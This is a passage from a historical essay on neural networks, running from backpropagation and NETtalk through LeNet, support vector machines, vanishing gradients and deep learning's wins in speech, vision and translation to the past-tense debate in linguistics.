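This single correction raises the filter's answer from 0.50 to 0.53. Step 3 uses the chain rule from calculus: if a weight affects a unit and the unit affects the error, the weight's effect on the error is the product of those two effects. A network with more layers repeats the step for each layer. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass. Without the backward pass, a computer could change one weight slightly, run the network again to see the effect, and do the same for every other weight, but this is impractical with thousands of weights.

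Rumelhart and his colleagues tested backpropagation on the exclusive-or. They first set the weights of a small network by hand, using a hidden unit that detects when both sensors are lit. Backpropagation then started from random weights and, after 558 passes through the four cases, reached the reverse solution, in which the hidden unit detects when neither sensor is lit. The hidden unit had a weight of −6.4 from each sensor and a bias of 2.2. The output unit had a weight of −4.2 from each sensor, −9.4 from the hidden unit, and a bias of 6.3.

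| Sensors lit | Hidden unit's sum | Hidden unit's output | Output unit's sum | Answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.2 | 0.90 | −2.2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| One | −4.2 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Both | −10.6 | 0.00 | −2.1 | 0.11 | 0 |

The hidden unit is on only when neither sensor is lit, and it then switches the output off. (The trainers aimed for 0.1 and 0.9, because a unit of this kind can reach 0 or 1 only with infinitely large weights.)

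Backpropagation always moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error, so it can get stuck at a setting that every small change makes worse, even when a much better one exists elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on the exclusive-or problem hundreds of times, and two runs got stuck. In 1988 Minsky and Papert replied, correctly, that toy problems could not settle whether the method would work on larger ones. They said such methods had always worked on easy problems and had usually become impractical on larger ones. A network that learned parity for just four inputs had needed 45,200 presentations of input patterns, and they saw no way to tell whether this was good or bad.

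### Why it took until 1986

Parts of backpropagation were much older. Rosenblatt wrote about "back-propagating" errors in 1962 but had no theory of how to do it. Control engineers used closely related calculations in the 1960s. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a student at the University of Helsinki, worked out the general form of the backward pass in his master's thesis to trace how rounding errors build up in a long calculation. He did not apply it to neural networks.

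As a doctoral student at Harvard, Paul Werbos went to see Minsky in 1970 or 1971 and told him he had a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*. Minsky thought it unpromising. By Werbos's account, a Harvard scientist told him in 1972 that a clear paper on training multilayer perceptrons was not enough for a doctorate, so his 1974 thesis applied the method to political forecasting. Most of this comes from Werbos, but Minsky brought up the episode with Olazaran unprompted. He remembered thinking that the method converged slowly and would probably get stuck, and he said the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for it. Rumelhart said he had not heard of Werbos until well after his own work came out. David Parker and Yann LeCun independently arrived at similar methods in about 1985.

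Werbos had derived backpropagation, but Rumelhart's group had working networks that anyone could copy. Computers had also become cheaper. Papert's claim that the demonstrations could have run in 1970 is plausible for the exclusive-or demonstration, but the larger networks that soon followed took days to train on a 1980s minicomputer.

The new method also reached cognitive scientists, who model how people think. Rumelhart was a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, and a Navy program for research on personnel and training partly funded his group. According to Communications of the ACM, symbolic AI's hold on computer science had left room for neural networks in cognitive science. Readers in that field cared about what a network learned as well as how well it performed. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, a short paper in *Nature*, Rumelhart, Hinton and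 Williams (1986) stressed that hidden units came to represent useful features that nobody had programmed. A related model of how children learn past tenses also drew in linguists and started a separate dispute.

### A network that read aloud

NETtalk impressed people more than any other demonstration. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) trained it to turn letters into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. It took in seven letters or spaces at a time and had to give the sound of the middle one, such as the *c* in "a cat". It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 weights. Played through a speech synthesizer, its output was babble at first, then something like words, and after ten passes through the training text people could understand it.

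| Test | Phonemes correct |
|---|---|
| A child's speech: 1,024 training words | 95% |
| The same child: 439 new words | 78% |
| Dictionary: 1,000 training words, no hidden units | 82% |
| Dictionary: 1,000 training words, 120 hidden units | 98% |
| Dictionary: all 20,012 words, after training on those 1,000 | 77% |

These figures measure accuracy on individual sounds rather than whole words. If errors fell at random, a network that got 78% of sounds right would get every sound right in only about 29% of five-sound words. Even a network without hidden units, which had a single adjustable layer much like the perceptron, learned most of the task, but adding hidden units cut errors on training words from 18% to 2%.

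NETtalk also performed worse than a baseline, DECtalk, a commercial program with a pronunciation dictionary and hand-written rules. Admirers of NETtalk replied that its creators had built it in a summer, while DECtalk took about 15 years. Dennis Klatt, whose research was behind DECtalk, objected that the comparable part of DECtalk had taken only three years. Even so, this was the kind of comparison that Laudan's test calls for.

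Sejnowski and Rosenberg then tried to find out what the hidden units were doing. One responded only to vowels, but most helped represent several regularities at once. Three networks trained from different random weights ended up with completely different weights. Yet in all three, the patterns of activity across the hidden units separated vowels from consonants and grouped the sounds in much the same way. The researchers concluded that stable structure should be sought in groups of units rather than in single units or connections.

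### DARPA's study of 1988

By one count of publications, the number of neural network researchers grew from about 200 in 1986 to 1,200 in 1988. In October 1987 DARPA, which had long since dropped the subject, commissioned a study directed by Bernard Widrow. The study led to a proposal for an eight-year, $390 million program. DARPA approved $33 million for 28 months, or about $14 million a year instead of the proposed $49 million.

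One DARPA manager called neural networks "more important than the atom bomb". Craig Fields, the agency's deputy director of research, more cautiously described the program as a gamble that large networks would work on large problems as small networks had on small ones, and he admitted that the theory was not good enough to support this. One of the program's three aims was therefore to compare neural networks with existing methods on tasks such as recognizing continuous speech. This was sensible because the existing evidence was thin and the comparison would improve it whichever method won.

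### From postal codes to bank checks

Rosenblatt's perceptron could not recognize a square on the left and a square on the right as the same shape. LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories designed convolutional networks to deal with this problem. Each unit in the first layer receives input from a small patch of the picture, and units at different positions share the same weights. In LeNet 1, an early version, units at all 576 positions shared one set of 25 weights and a bias, so once the network had learned to detect a stroke in one place, it could detect it everywhere. The next layer averaged neighboring outputs, which made the exact position matter less. The network learned all its weights by backpropagation. LeNet 1 needed about 100,000 multiplications for each picture but had only about 3,000 separate weights to learn.

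The first data came from the US Postal Service, which wanted to read handwritten ZIP codes. In 1996, after field trials, NCR put Bell Laboratories' digit reader into its commercial check-reading machines. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) reported that the system was reading millions of checks a month. This was much better evidence than NETtalk because banks relied on the system's output.

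### Why error signals disappear

The digit readers had only a few layers. Networks with many layers were much harder to train, for a reason that follows from step 3 of the method. On its way back through the network, the error signal is multiplied by a weight and a slope at each layer, and the slope is at most 0.25. With weights of 1, a signal of 1 shrinks along any one path to at most

- 0.25 after one layer,
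- about 0.001 after five layers,
- about 0.000001 after ten layers.

The early layers then hardly learn at all. Larger weights don't reliably fix this. With a weight of 8 and a slope of 0.25, the signal doubles at every layer and is 1,024 times as strong after ten, which makes training unstable. Large weights also tend to push units' outputs close to 0 or 1, where the slope is nearly zero (0.0099 at an output of 0.99).

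Sepp Hochreiter's 1991 diploma thesis in Munich analyzed how the training signal shrinks as it passes back through a network's layers. The problem is worst in recurrent networks, which take in a sequence one item at a time and feed their own earlier outputs back in, so that a sentence of 20 words acts like 20 layers. In 1994 Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi showed that if such a network can hold information reliably despite noise, then whatever its weights, the training signal from earlier steps must shrink exponentially with time. This makes it very hard to teach the network what to remember.

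This was stronger evidence than the intuitive judgment in *Perceptrons* because it identified what went wrong and how quickly. But it applied only to certain kinds of networks trained by following the error downhill. It left open whether good weights existed and whether the units could be redesigned. In 1997 Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber redesigned the units to include a memory that passes from one step to the next at a weight of exactly 1, so the signal along that path does not shrink. Their design became important only years later.

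### The widest margin

By then neural networks had a strong competitor from the same laboratory. Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories had developed the support vector machine, a way of dividing examples into two classes. For example, a spam filter might count exclamation marks, with training data in which ordinary emails have at most 2 and spam has at least 6. Any cutoff between 2 and 6 classifies these examples correctly. A support vector machine sets the cutoff at 4, which leaves the widest possible margin on both sides. Only the emails with exactly 2 or exactly 6 exclamation marks, called support vectors, affect the cutoff. A later version, by Corinna Cortes and Vapnik, allows some examples on the wrong side, with a penalty.

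With two measurements the cutoff becomes a line, and with more it becomes a plane or its equivalent in higher dimensions. No line can compute the exclusive-or of sensors A and B, but a plane can if A × B is added as a third measurement. Support vector machines use the same trick with far more products. A picture of 20 by 20 pixels has more than a billion products of four pixels, too many to list. But to compare two pictures on all of these products, a computer only has to multiply the corresponding pixels, add up the 400 results and raise the sum to the fourth power. It can classify a new picture by comparing it in this way with each support vector.

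The method was attractive because finding the widest margin has a single best solution, like finding the bottom of a bowl, so two people with the same data and settings get the same answer. Neural networks started from random weights, so training could lead to different solutions from the same data. Designing a network also took skill.

The other attraction was theory. Vapnik had studied the gap between a method's error on its training examples and its error on new ones. As LeCun and colleagues summarized this work, the gap is roughly

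*k* × (*h*/*P*)ᵅ

where *P* is the number of training examples, *h* is the method's capacity to fit complicated patterns, *k* is a constant and α is between 0.5 and 1. If α is 0.5, four times as many examples halve the gap. A billion products would normally mean an enormous capacity, but Vapnik showed that a wide margin keeps it low.

His theory also produced upper limits on the error rate, including one based on the number of support vectors. If a training example is not a support vector, training without it produces the same machine, which still classifies it correctly. The error rate on new examples is therefore, on average, no higher than the share of training examples that are support vectors.

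### A difference of a few digits

*Learning Algorithms for Classification* (1995), by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, compared both methods on the same handwritten digits. Vapnik and Cortes were co-authors, so the test was probably not biased against their method. In an earlier competition, entrants who expected under 1% error did far worse on the final test. The training digits had come from census workers and the test digits from high school students. The researchers learned from this and mixed both groups in a new collection, MNIST, with 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for this test.

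| Method | Error rate | Seconds per digit | Days of training | Memory, in megabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer network | 8.4% | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.016 |
| Support vector machine | 1.1% | 2 | 10 | 11 |
| LeNet 4 | 1.1% | 0.03 | 14 | 0.068 |
| LeNet 5 | 0.9% | 0.04 | 20 | 0.24 |
| Three LeNet 4s combined | 0.7% | about 0.05 | 35 | 0.21 |

The support vector machine and LeNet 4 tied. LeNet 5 made about 20 fewer mistakes in 10,000 than each of them, though each count was uncertain by about 10 either way. LeNet 5 and the combined network also had the help of extra training digits, which a computer made by distorting the originals. In 1998 LeNet 5 had an error rate of 0.95% without the distorted digits and 0.8% with them.

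The tie was impressive for the support vector machine, which had no built-in knowledge of pictures. It would have done just as well if the pixels of every digit had been scrambled in the same way, whereas a convolutional network relies on neighboring pixels being related. But the networks were much more practical. LeNet 4 was more than 60 times as fast as the support vector machine and needed less than a hundredth of the memory. Reading checks also requires finding where one digit ends and the next begins, and a network could learn during training to reject badly cut pieces.

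The theoretical limits on error were too loose to predict actual accuracy. The support vector machine kept about 25,000 of the 60,000 training digits as support vectors, so the simple limit on its error rate was about 42%, but its measured error rate was 1.1%. An ordinary neural network with about 123,000 weights, twice as many as there were training examples, should have memorized the examples and failed on new digits, but its error rate was only 1.6%. LeCun and colleagues called this "somewhat of a mystery". They suspected that the small weights at the start of training make a large network behave like a simple one, and that its capacity grows only as the weights do.

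### What a funder could have concluded in 2000

Researchers turned away from neural networks anyway. In 2003 Patrice Simard and two colleagues at Microsoft recalled that the organizers of the field's main conference had noticed in 2000 that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while papers with "support vector machines" were more likely to be. According to Communications of the ACM, neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s, despite the interest in them in the mid-1990s.

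Researchers preferred support vector machines largely for their mathematics and ease of use, and for many these were good reasons. Someone with a few hundred medical records and no time to design a network could sensibly choose a method that gave the same answer every time. But a funder who took the elegance of the theory as evidence of better results would have been mistaken, since the measured error rates on digits showed no advantage.

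The vanishing error signal justified caution about recurrent networks and very deep ones. It mattered little for convolutional networks with a few layers, which banks were already using. Their error rates had fallen from 1.7% for LeNet 1 to 1.1% for LeNet 4, and tests with 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 training digits suggested that more data would help further. In 1995 LeCun and his colleagues had predicted that the advantage of neural networks would grow as datasets grew.

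A reasonable funder could therefore have supported both programs, especially since competition between them had spurred work on neural networks at Bell Laboratories. LeNet 1's designers built LeNet 4 and LeNet 5 because support vector machines and other rivals had beaten it. The funder could also have paid for a harder test. The best methods had error rates of around 1% on handwritten digits, so digits could no longer show which approach would do better on photographs or speech, where there was far more room to improve.

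## Deep learning wins over speech, vision and translation, 2004 to 2017

After 2000 a few university groups kept working on neural networks, mainly those led by Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Yann LeCun in New York, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano. Hinton called the work deep learning because the networks had many layers between input and output. Between 2009 and 2017, deep learning replaced the best existing methods in speech recognition, computer vision and machine translation.

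### A small program in Canada

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) runs programs that connect researchers across countries and disciplines. Hinton had been a member since 1987. In 2004 he, Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded it to start one called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton led for ten years. They proposed to find out how the brain learns to interpret what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). LeCun and Andrew Ng joined, and CIFAR's *Our Story* also mentions biologists, physicists, electrical engineers and psychologists.

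About 15 people came to an early meeting at a Vancouver hotel. The money, most of it from Canadian taxpayers, paid for meetings like this one and, from 2005, for a one-week summer school in Toronto, which took 28 students in its first year.

CIFAR funds its programs for five years and renews most of them at least once, according to Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*. CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* dates this program's first renewal to 2008. At that point its members had had little success on the field's benchmarks. Jitendra Malik, a leading vision researcher who was then a skeptic, recalls in Communications of the ACM that they put much of their effort into learning without labels, which did little to improve their benchmark results. A reviewer who required benchmark success would have closed the program in 2008, a year before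 its methods began to work on speech.

Much of this history comes from CIFAR itself, and few people write up small programs on unpopular ideas that led nowhere, so a funder can't tell from it how often such programs succeed.

### Training one layer at a time

In 2006 Hinton and his colleagues published a way around the vanishing error signal, which had left the early layers of a deep network almost untrained. They trained the layers one at a time, without labels, before backpropagation started. This first stage is called pretraining. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, describe how it works:

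1. The computer feeds a training example, such as a picture, to the first layer. Each hidden unit switches on or off, with a probability that depends on its weighted inputs.
2. The computer runs the same connections backward to reconstruct the picture from the hidden units alone, then works out the hidden units again from the reconstruction.
3. For each weight, it multiplies the pixel by the hidden unit, once for the real picture and once for the reconstruction. The weight changes by a learning rate times the difference.
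4. Once the layer is trained, its hidden units supply the data for training the next layer in the same way.
5. After the last layer, the computer adds output units and trains the whole network by backpropagation on labeled examples.

Suppose a pixel and a hidden unit are both on for the real picture, so their product is 1. In the reconstruction the pixel is 0.3 and the hidden unit is 0.8, so their product is 0.24. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight between them rises by 0.076, which makes the pixel brighter in the next reconstruction. Hidden units that can rebuild a picture must capture regularities in it, such as strokes, so their weights give backpropagation a better starting point than random weights.

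The method worked, but the explanation for its success turned out to be mostly wrong. On one large speech task, pretraining lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point. In another experiment, a network trained on 24 hours of recordings got 69.6% of spoken search requests right. Adding about 24 more hours of recordings to pretraining raised this to 69.8%, while adding the same recordings with labels to backpropagation raised it to 71.7%.

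In *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury concluded that when labeled data is plentiful, pretraining mainly sets the starting weights to about the right size. Random starting weights can achieve this with much less effort, as long as they are sized so that the error signal doesn't shrink or grow much from layer to layer. Pretraining still helps when labeled examples are scarce.

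They also admit that the original recipe rested on "a lot of intuitive guesses", and that training was too slow to find out which of them mattered. In Lakatos's terms, pretraining belonged to the protective belt. The core assumption, that networks with many learned layers would outperform shallow ones, survived. Pretraining was still useful because it gave researchers a reason to try deep networks again when most of them thought the effort was hopeless.

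### Speech: three years

The 2012 paper by Hinton and colleagues was a joint report from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. Their systems kept the hidden Markov models that IBM had introduced in the 1970s and changed only the part that calculated how well a short slice of sound fit each hidden state. The standard method, a Gaussian mixture, described the sounds of each state with a set of bell curves. The new systems instead used a deep network that took in 11 neighboring slices at once and gave a probability for each of several thousand states.

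The best-known result is on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations. The test recordings came from a 2003 evaluation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (formerly the National Bureau of Standards).

| System | Hours of training speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 309 | 27.4% |
| Network with 1 hidden layer, one slice of sound | 309 | 29.4% |
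| Network with 1 hidden layer, 11 slices | 309 | 25.7% |
| Network with 7 hidden layers, 11 slices | 309 | 19.6% |
| The same network after refinements | 309 | 18.5% |
| Gaussian mixtures, several passes over each recording | 2,000 | 18.6% |

The seven-layer network had no more weights than the one-layer network with the same input, so the six-point gap between them came from depth, not size. The seven-layer network also did as well as a more elaborate version of the old method trained on more than six times as much speech. The one-layer results help explain why speech researchers had dropped neural networks in the 1990s. Such networks improved too little on Gaussian mixtures to be worth the trouble.

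The network's largest gain in the paper was on Switchboard, where it removed a third of the errors. It removed 23% of errors on Google's voice input, 9% on YouTube videos and 7% on broadcast news.

The first results, in 2009, were much less impressive, with a deep network only slightly better than the best single rival on a small set of recorded sentences. But researchers at Microsoft found that the two systems made very different mistakes, and took this as a reason to look further. Hinton and two graduate students then spent a summer at the company. Within months they had matched a system Microsoft had been developing for more than a decade, as Thomas Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM. Another of Hinton's students took the method to Google, which soon put it on Android phones.

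Speech recognition researchers took about three years to switch to neural networks, from the first small result to a joint statement by three competing companies and a university. Each company had compared the network with a system it had spent years tuning and would have preferred to keep, so their agreement is more convincing than a higher score from Toronto alone would have been.

### Vision: one or two years

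ImageNet is a collection of about 15 million photographs that Fei-Fei Li's group assembled from the web. Paid online workers sorted them into some 22,000 categories. From 2010, an annual contest used a subset of 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories and 150,000 test pictures. In 2012 the organizers kept the test answers secret.

The main score was top-5 error. A program gave five labels for each picture, and it made an error only if the correct label was not among them. If a photo labeled "sofa" also showed a dog, a program that answered "dog" first and "sofa" second was still right. Five random guesses would all be wrong 99.5% of the time.

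The winning entries in the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet competitions converted each picture into hand-designed features, such as the directions of edges in small patches, and passed these to support vector machines. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, in the 2012 competition and described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). AlexNet's top-5 error was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the second-best team.

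That comparison slightly overstates AlexNet's advantage, because the version that scored 15.3% was also trained on extra pictures from the rest of ImageNet. With only the contest's pictures, the error was 16.4% when several networks were averaged and 18.2% for a single network, which would still have won easily.

AlexNet was a convolutional network like LeCun's digit readers, but with eight layers of weights instead of a few. It learned by backpropagation from random starting weights, without pretraining. It had 60 million weights, about 20,000 times as many as LeNet 1. Its hidden units output 0 for a negative sum and passed a positive sum on unchanged. The slope of such a unit is 1 when the sum is positive, so it does not shrink the error signal as the older units did. In a test on smaller pictures, a network with these units learned six times as fast as one with the older units.

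Graphics processors, chips built for video games, made training at this size practical because they do many multiplications at once. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two of them in five to six days. Hinton and colleagues estimated that one such chip speeds up training of deep speech networks 10 to 100 times. At that rate, one training run of AlexNet would have taken between two months and a year and a half on ordinary processors.

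The labeled pictures mattered as much. Most earlier collections had tens of thousands of pictures, few enough for a network of this size to memorize, and even 1.2 million were not quite enough to prevent this. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits of information, so the labels supplied about 12 million bits to set 60 million weights. The team therefore cut slightly shifted patches from each picture and mirrored them, which gave 2,048 versions of each. It also switched off a random half of the units in two layers at every training step, so that no unit could depend on particular others.

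Vision researchers had been hard to persuade. At about this time the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because, according to Krizhevsky and colleagues, it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Malik had told Hinton that only results on the field's own datasets of real photographs would convince people. Malik heard the ImageNet results at a workshop, where everyone was impressed but argued about whether other groups could reproduce them and whether the method would work on other tasks, such as locating objects in a picture.

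Krizhevsky had published his code, so skeptics could check his results. Malik writes that the evidence was clear within a year or two. One group had adapted AlexNet to find objects in images and got the best results so far on an older dataset that vision researchers trusted. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organizers' history, reports that 24 teams took part in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined. The vast majority of entries that year used deep convolutional networks, and almost all did in 2014.

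| Year | Winning top-5 error |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.57% |
| 2017 | 2.25% |

A trained person has an error rate of about 5% on this task, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The organizers retired the classification contest after 2017 because it had little left to measure.

### Translation: two years

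By 2014 the standard translation systems were phrase-based descendants of IBM's Candide, which translated short sequences of words instead of single words. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), Sutskever, Vinyals and Le tried to do the entire translation with two recurrent networks, built from the memory units that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had designed in 1997. The first network read an English sentence word by word and turned it into a list of 8,000 numbers. The second turned that list into French, one word at a time. Training used 12 million sentence pairs and took ten days on eight graphics processors.

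Simply reversing the order of the English words in the input produced a large gain, raising a single network's score from 26.2 to 30.6 on BLEU, the automatic measure from 2002, here on a scale from 0 to 100. In a three-word sentence in the usual order, each English word is about three steps from its French counterpart. In reverse order, the first pair is only one step apart, so the error signal has a short path from which learning can start.

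| System, English to French | BLEU |
|---|---|
| One pair of networks | 30.6 |
| Phrase-based baseline | 33.3 |
| Five pairs of networks combined | 34.8 |
| Baseline, with networks helping to choose among its 1,000 best candidates | 36.5 |
| Best phrase-based system | 37.0 |

The networks beat the baseline but lost to the best phrase-based system, so people who needed translations in 2014 had no reason to switch. But the result gave researchers a reason to work on the networks, because a first attempt had come within about two points of a method refined for more than a decade.

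The gap closed in two years. Bengio's group in Montreal developed attention, which removed the need to encode every sentence as a single fixed-length list of numbers. Before choosing each French word, the second network gives a weight to every word in the English sentence and takes a weighted average of the numbers that represent those words. When the next word should be *faim*, most of the weight can go to "hungry".

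In 2016 Google built a neural system to replace its phrase-based production translation system. Wu, Schuster and colleagues explain in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) that earlier neural systems were slow, handled rare words badly and sometimes skipped part of a sentence. Google split rare words into pieces and added a penalty for leaving words out. The encoder and decoder each had eight layers. Plain stacks of that depth trained poorly, so Google added each layer's input to its output, which gave the error signal a path around the layer.

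People fluent in both languages rated translations of 500 sentences in each direction on a scale from 0 to 6. From Chinese to English, Google's old system averaged 3.69, its new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64. The new system closed 60% of the gap between the old system and the human translators, and between 58% and 87% in the other five directions. Google called the result a 60% reduction in errors, although the raters scored translations rather than counting errors. The sentences were short and out of context, and Google was testing its own product.

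Better evidence came from outside the company. At an annual translation contest in 2016, human judges ranked the University of Edinburgh's neural systems first or tied for first in 7 of 8 translation directions, among systems that used only the contest's training data (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016, *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16*). *The University of Edinburgh's Neural MT Systems for WMT17* (2017) reports a tie for first in 11 of 12 directions a year later. A group in Qatar built strong systems with both the older and the neural method to test whether the neural one was better. It scored 2 BLEU points higher from Arabic to English and gained less from English to Arabic (Durrani, Dalvi and colleagues, 2017, *QCRI Machine Translation Systems for IWSLT 16*).

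Neural systems did not yet have a large advantage for every language pair. *The AMU-UEDIN Submission to the WMT16 News Translation Task* (2016) reported a difference of only half a BLEU point between the best neural system and a phrase-based one for Russian to English, and a combination of the two beat both.

Machine translation researchers took longer to convince than vision researchers, probably because their field had no single result as lopsided as that of the 2012 ImageNet contest. The comparison is imperfect, because by 2014 they had already seen researchers in speech and vision change their minds, which should have made them quicker to convince.

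### Could it have happened sooner?

Krizhevsky and colleagues conclude that deep networks in the 1980s had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". The results mostly support this explanation, though it is convenient for people who had backed the approach all along. AlexNet used LeCun's design and the learning method of 1986. Its new units, and starting weights of the right size, were simple enough for someone to have tried in 1990, but nobody could then run enough large experiments to learn that these details mattered.

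In vision, the timing of deep learning's success depended on the availability of data. Li's group published ImageNet in 2009 and the contest began in 2010, so AlexNet came at most three years after it became possible to train and test a network on that many labeled photographs. Before then, a fair comparison on the available pictures might well have favored support vector machines again. Speech researchers, by contrast, had public collections with hundreds of hours of transcribed conversation years before 2009. Their main obstacles were slow computers and the belief that extra layers were not worth training.

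In 2004, the record of LeCun's digit readers was enough to justify funding a program the size of CIFAR's, but not enough to conclude that neural networks would take over. A funder could also have paid for a much larger set of labeled photographs. Krizhevsky and colleagues call ImageNet, which was such a set, "the essential missing ingredient". Someone who expected neural networks to fail would have had just as good a reason to fund it, since any method could enter the ImageNet contest.

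## Rules or networks? The dispute over language, 1986 to 2026

By 2017 neural networks translated better than any system built on rules or phrase counts, but this did not settle whether people use rules when they speak. Linguists and psychologists had been arguing about that since 1986, when Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* described a network that learned to turn "walk" into "walked" and "go" into "went".

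The past tense had looked like good evidence for rules. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko taught children invented verbs such as "rick", and many of them produced "ricked", which they could not have memorized. Children also tend to go through three stages. At first they get a few common past tenses right, including irregular ones like "went". Later they produce forms such as "goed", which they have not heard from adults, and eventually return to "went". The usual explanation was that a child memorizes words, then discovers the rule "add -ed" and applies it too widely, and finally learns the exceptions. Rumelhart and McClelland wanted to show that a machine with no such rule would go through the same stages.

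### A perceptron learns verbs

A simple network has a fixed number of input units, but verbs vary in length. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore broke each verb into overlapping groups of three sounds, counting the edge of the word as a sound. "Came" becomes edge-*k*-*ay*, *k*-*ay*-*m* and *ay*-*m*-edge. With 35 sounds there are 42,875 possible triples, and connecting every input triple to every output triple would have taken about two billion weights. They reduced the number of weights by describing triples by their features, such as "a stop consonant, then a vowel, then a nasal". Each triple switched on 16 of 460 features. Rumelhart and McClelland also switched on most of the closely similar features, so that whatever the network learned about one verb would carry over to verbs that sound like it.

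The 460 input units connected directly to 460 output units, with no hidden units. The network was a perceptron. Its makers trained it with Rosenblatt's learning rule, although Rumelhart was publishing backpropagation at the same time. Its only novelty was that each output unit fired with a probability that rose with the weighted sum of its inputs.

Training had two phases. The network first went through ten very common verbs ten times. Eight of these were irregular, such as "come" and "go". Then 410 less common verbs were added, 334 of them regular, and the network went through all 420 another 190 times. It did well on the common irregular verbs in the first phase. After the new verbs were added, forms with "-ed" were stronger than the correct irregular forms for about 20 rounds, and then the correct forms slowly recovered. Early in training, the typical error was to add the ending to the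 present tense, as in "goed". Errors like "wented" became relatively more common later, as they do in children.

A much smaller network, with eight inputs and eight outputs, helps to explain the dip. Each pattern switches on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to copy the first two numbers and swap 7 with 8, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8, but one exception, 1-4-7, stays as it is. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on the exception and one regular pattern, 20 times each, and it got nearly 90% of the units right. They then trained it on all 18 patterns. Seventeen of them pushed the weights toward the rule, and after ten rounds the network was applying the rule to the exception too. Once it made few mistakes on the regular patterns, they led to fewer corrections and no longer outweighed the corrections for the exception. After 500 rounds, the network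 got nearly everything right.

The full network was also tested on 86 verbs it had not been trained on, 72 of them regular. For 48 of the regular verbs, the correct form was its only strong response. For 12 more it gave both the correct form and a wrong one, for six it gave only wrong forms, and for another six, including "jump" and "warm", it gave no strong response. It was therefore right on 83% of the new regular verbs if the 12 mixed cases count as correct, and on 67% if they don't. Some of its errors were very strange, such as "membled" for "mailed". For irregular verbs it mostly produced forms like "catched", but its responses to "weep" and "cling" included "wept" and "clung".

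Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that the children in Berko's study put the regular ending on her invented verbs only 51% of the time. They concluded that a rule could accurately describe how people speak without being stored in their heads.

### Which criticisms applied to all networks

The psychologist Steven Pinker of MIT and the linguist Alan Prince of Brandeis University published the main reply, *On Language and Connectionism*, in 1988. They admired the model's precision, which was rare in the study of child language, but thought it failed at nearly everything its makers claimed for it.

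Several of their objections were to this particular network. Its coding could not distinguish *algal* from *algalgal*, two words in the Australian language Oykangand, because both contain the same triples. It also treated "slit" and "silt" as having no triples in common. For 28 percent of the new regular verbs, the network produced a seriously wrong form or none at all. They argued that children's mistakes did not excuse this, because children grow into adults who can inflect any verb they hear.

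Their best objection of this kind was to the training schedule. The dip came exactly when the experimenters raised the share of regular verbs from 20% to about 80%. Pinker and Prince checked records of four children's speech and found that regular verbs made up about half of the children's verbs at every stage, with no jump before the errors began. They found similar evidence in plurals. Of the 25 most common English nouns for countable objects, 21 have regular plurals, so irregular ones never dominate a child's vocabulary. Yet a boy named Adam said "feet" nine times in the recordings before he first said "foots".

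Critics also objected that the network had only links between particular sounds. A rule such as "add -ed to any verb" contains a variable, "any verb", that covers words the speaker has never met, whatever they sound like. Without such a variable, the network could fail on "jump" because its training verbs had not prepared it for those sounds. The critics also thought the network was too flexible, since it could just as easily have learned to form the past tense by saying the word backward, turning "brag" into "garb", which no human language does. Even if a network with hidden units avoided these problems, they argued, it might do so by carrying out the rules that linguists had already described, in which case the rules would still be the explanation.

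This last argument is hard to refute, but it is not a prediction that networks will fail. Pinker and Prince wrote that they saw no reason to be certain that networks with hidden units would fail to master the past tense, and no reason to expect them to succeed. When readers thought they had proved success impossible, Pinker and Prince, whose subject was how people master the past tense, answered in a letter that they had never claimed this.

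Supporters of rules thought that people memorize irregular forms and produce regular ones by rule. For example, people say that a hockey player "high-sticked" an opponent, not "high-stuck" him, because the verb comes from a noun, and such verbs take the regular ending even when they sound like irregular ones. McClelland and Patterson argued in 2002 that children acquire the regular ending gradually and that a verb's sound and meaning both affect how people use the ending. Neither would be expected if the rule applied to any verb. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) looked back at the debate after 25 years and found it unclear who had won.

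### The same task, thirty years later

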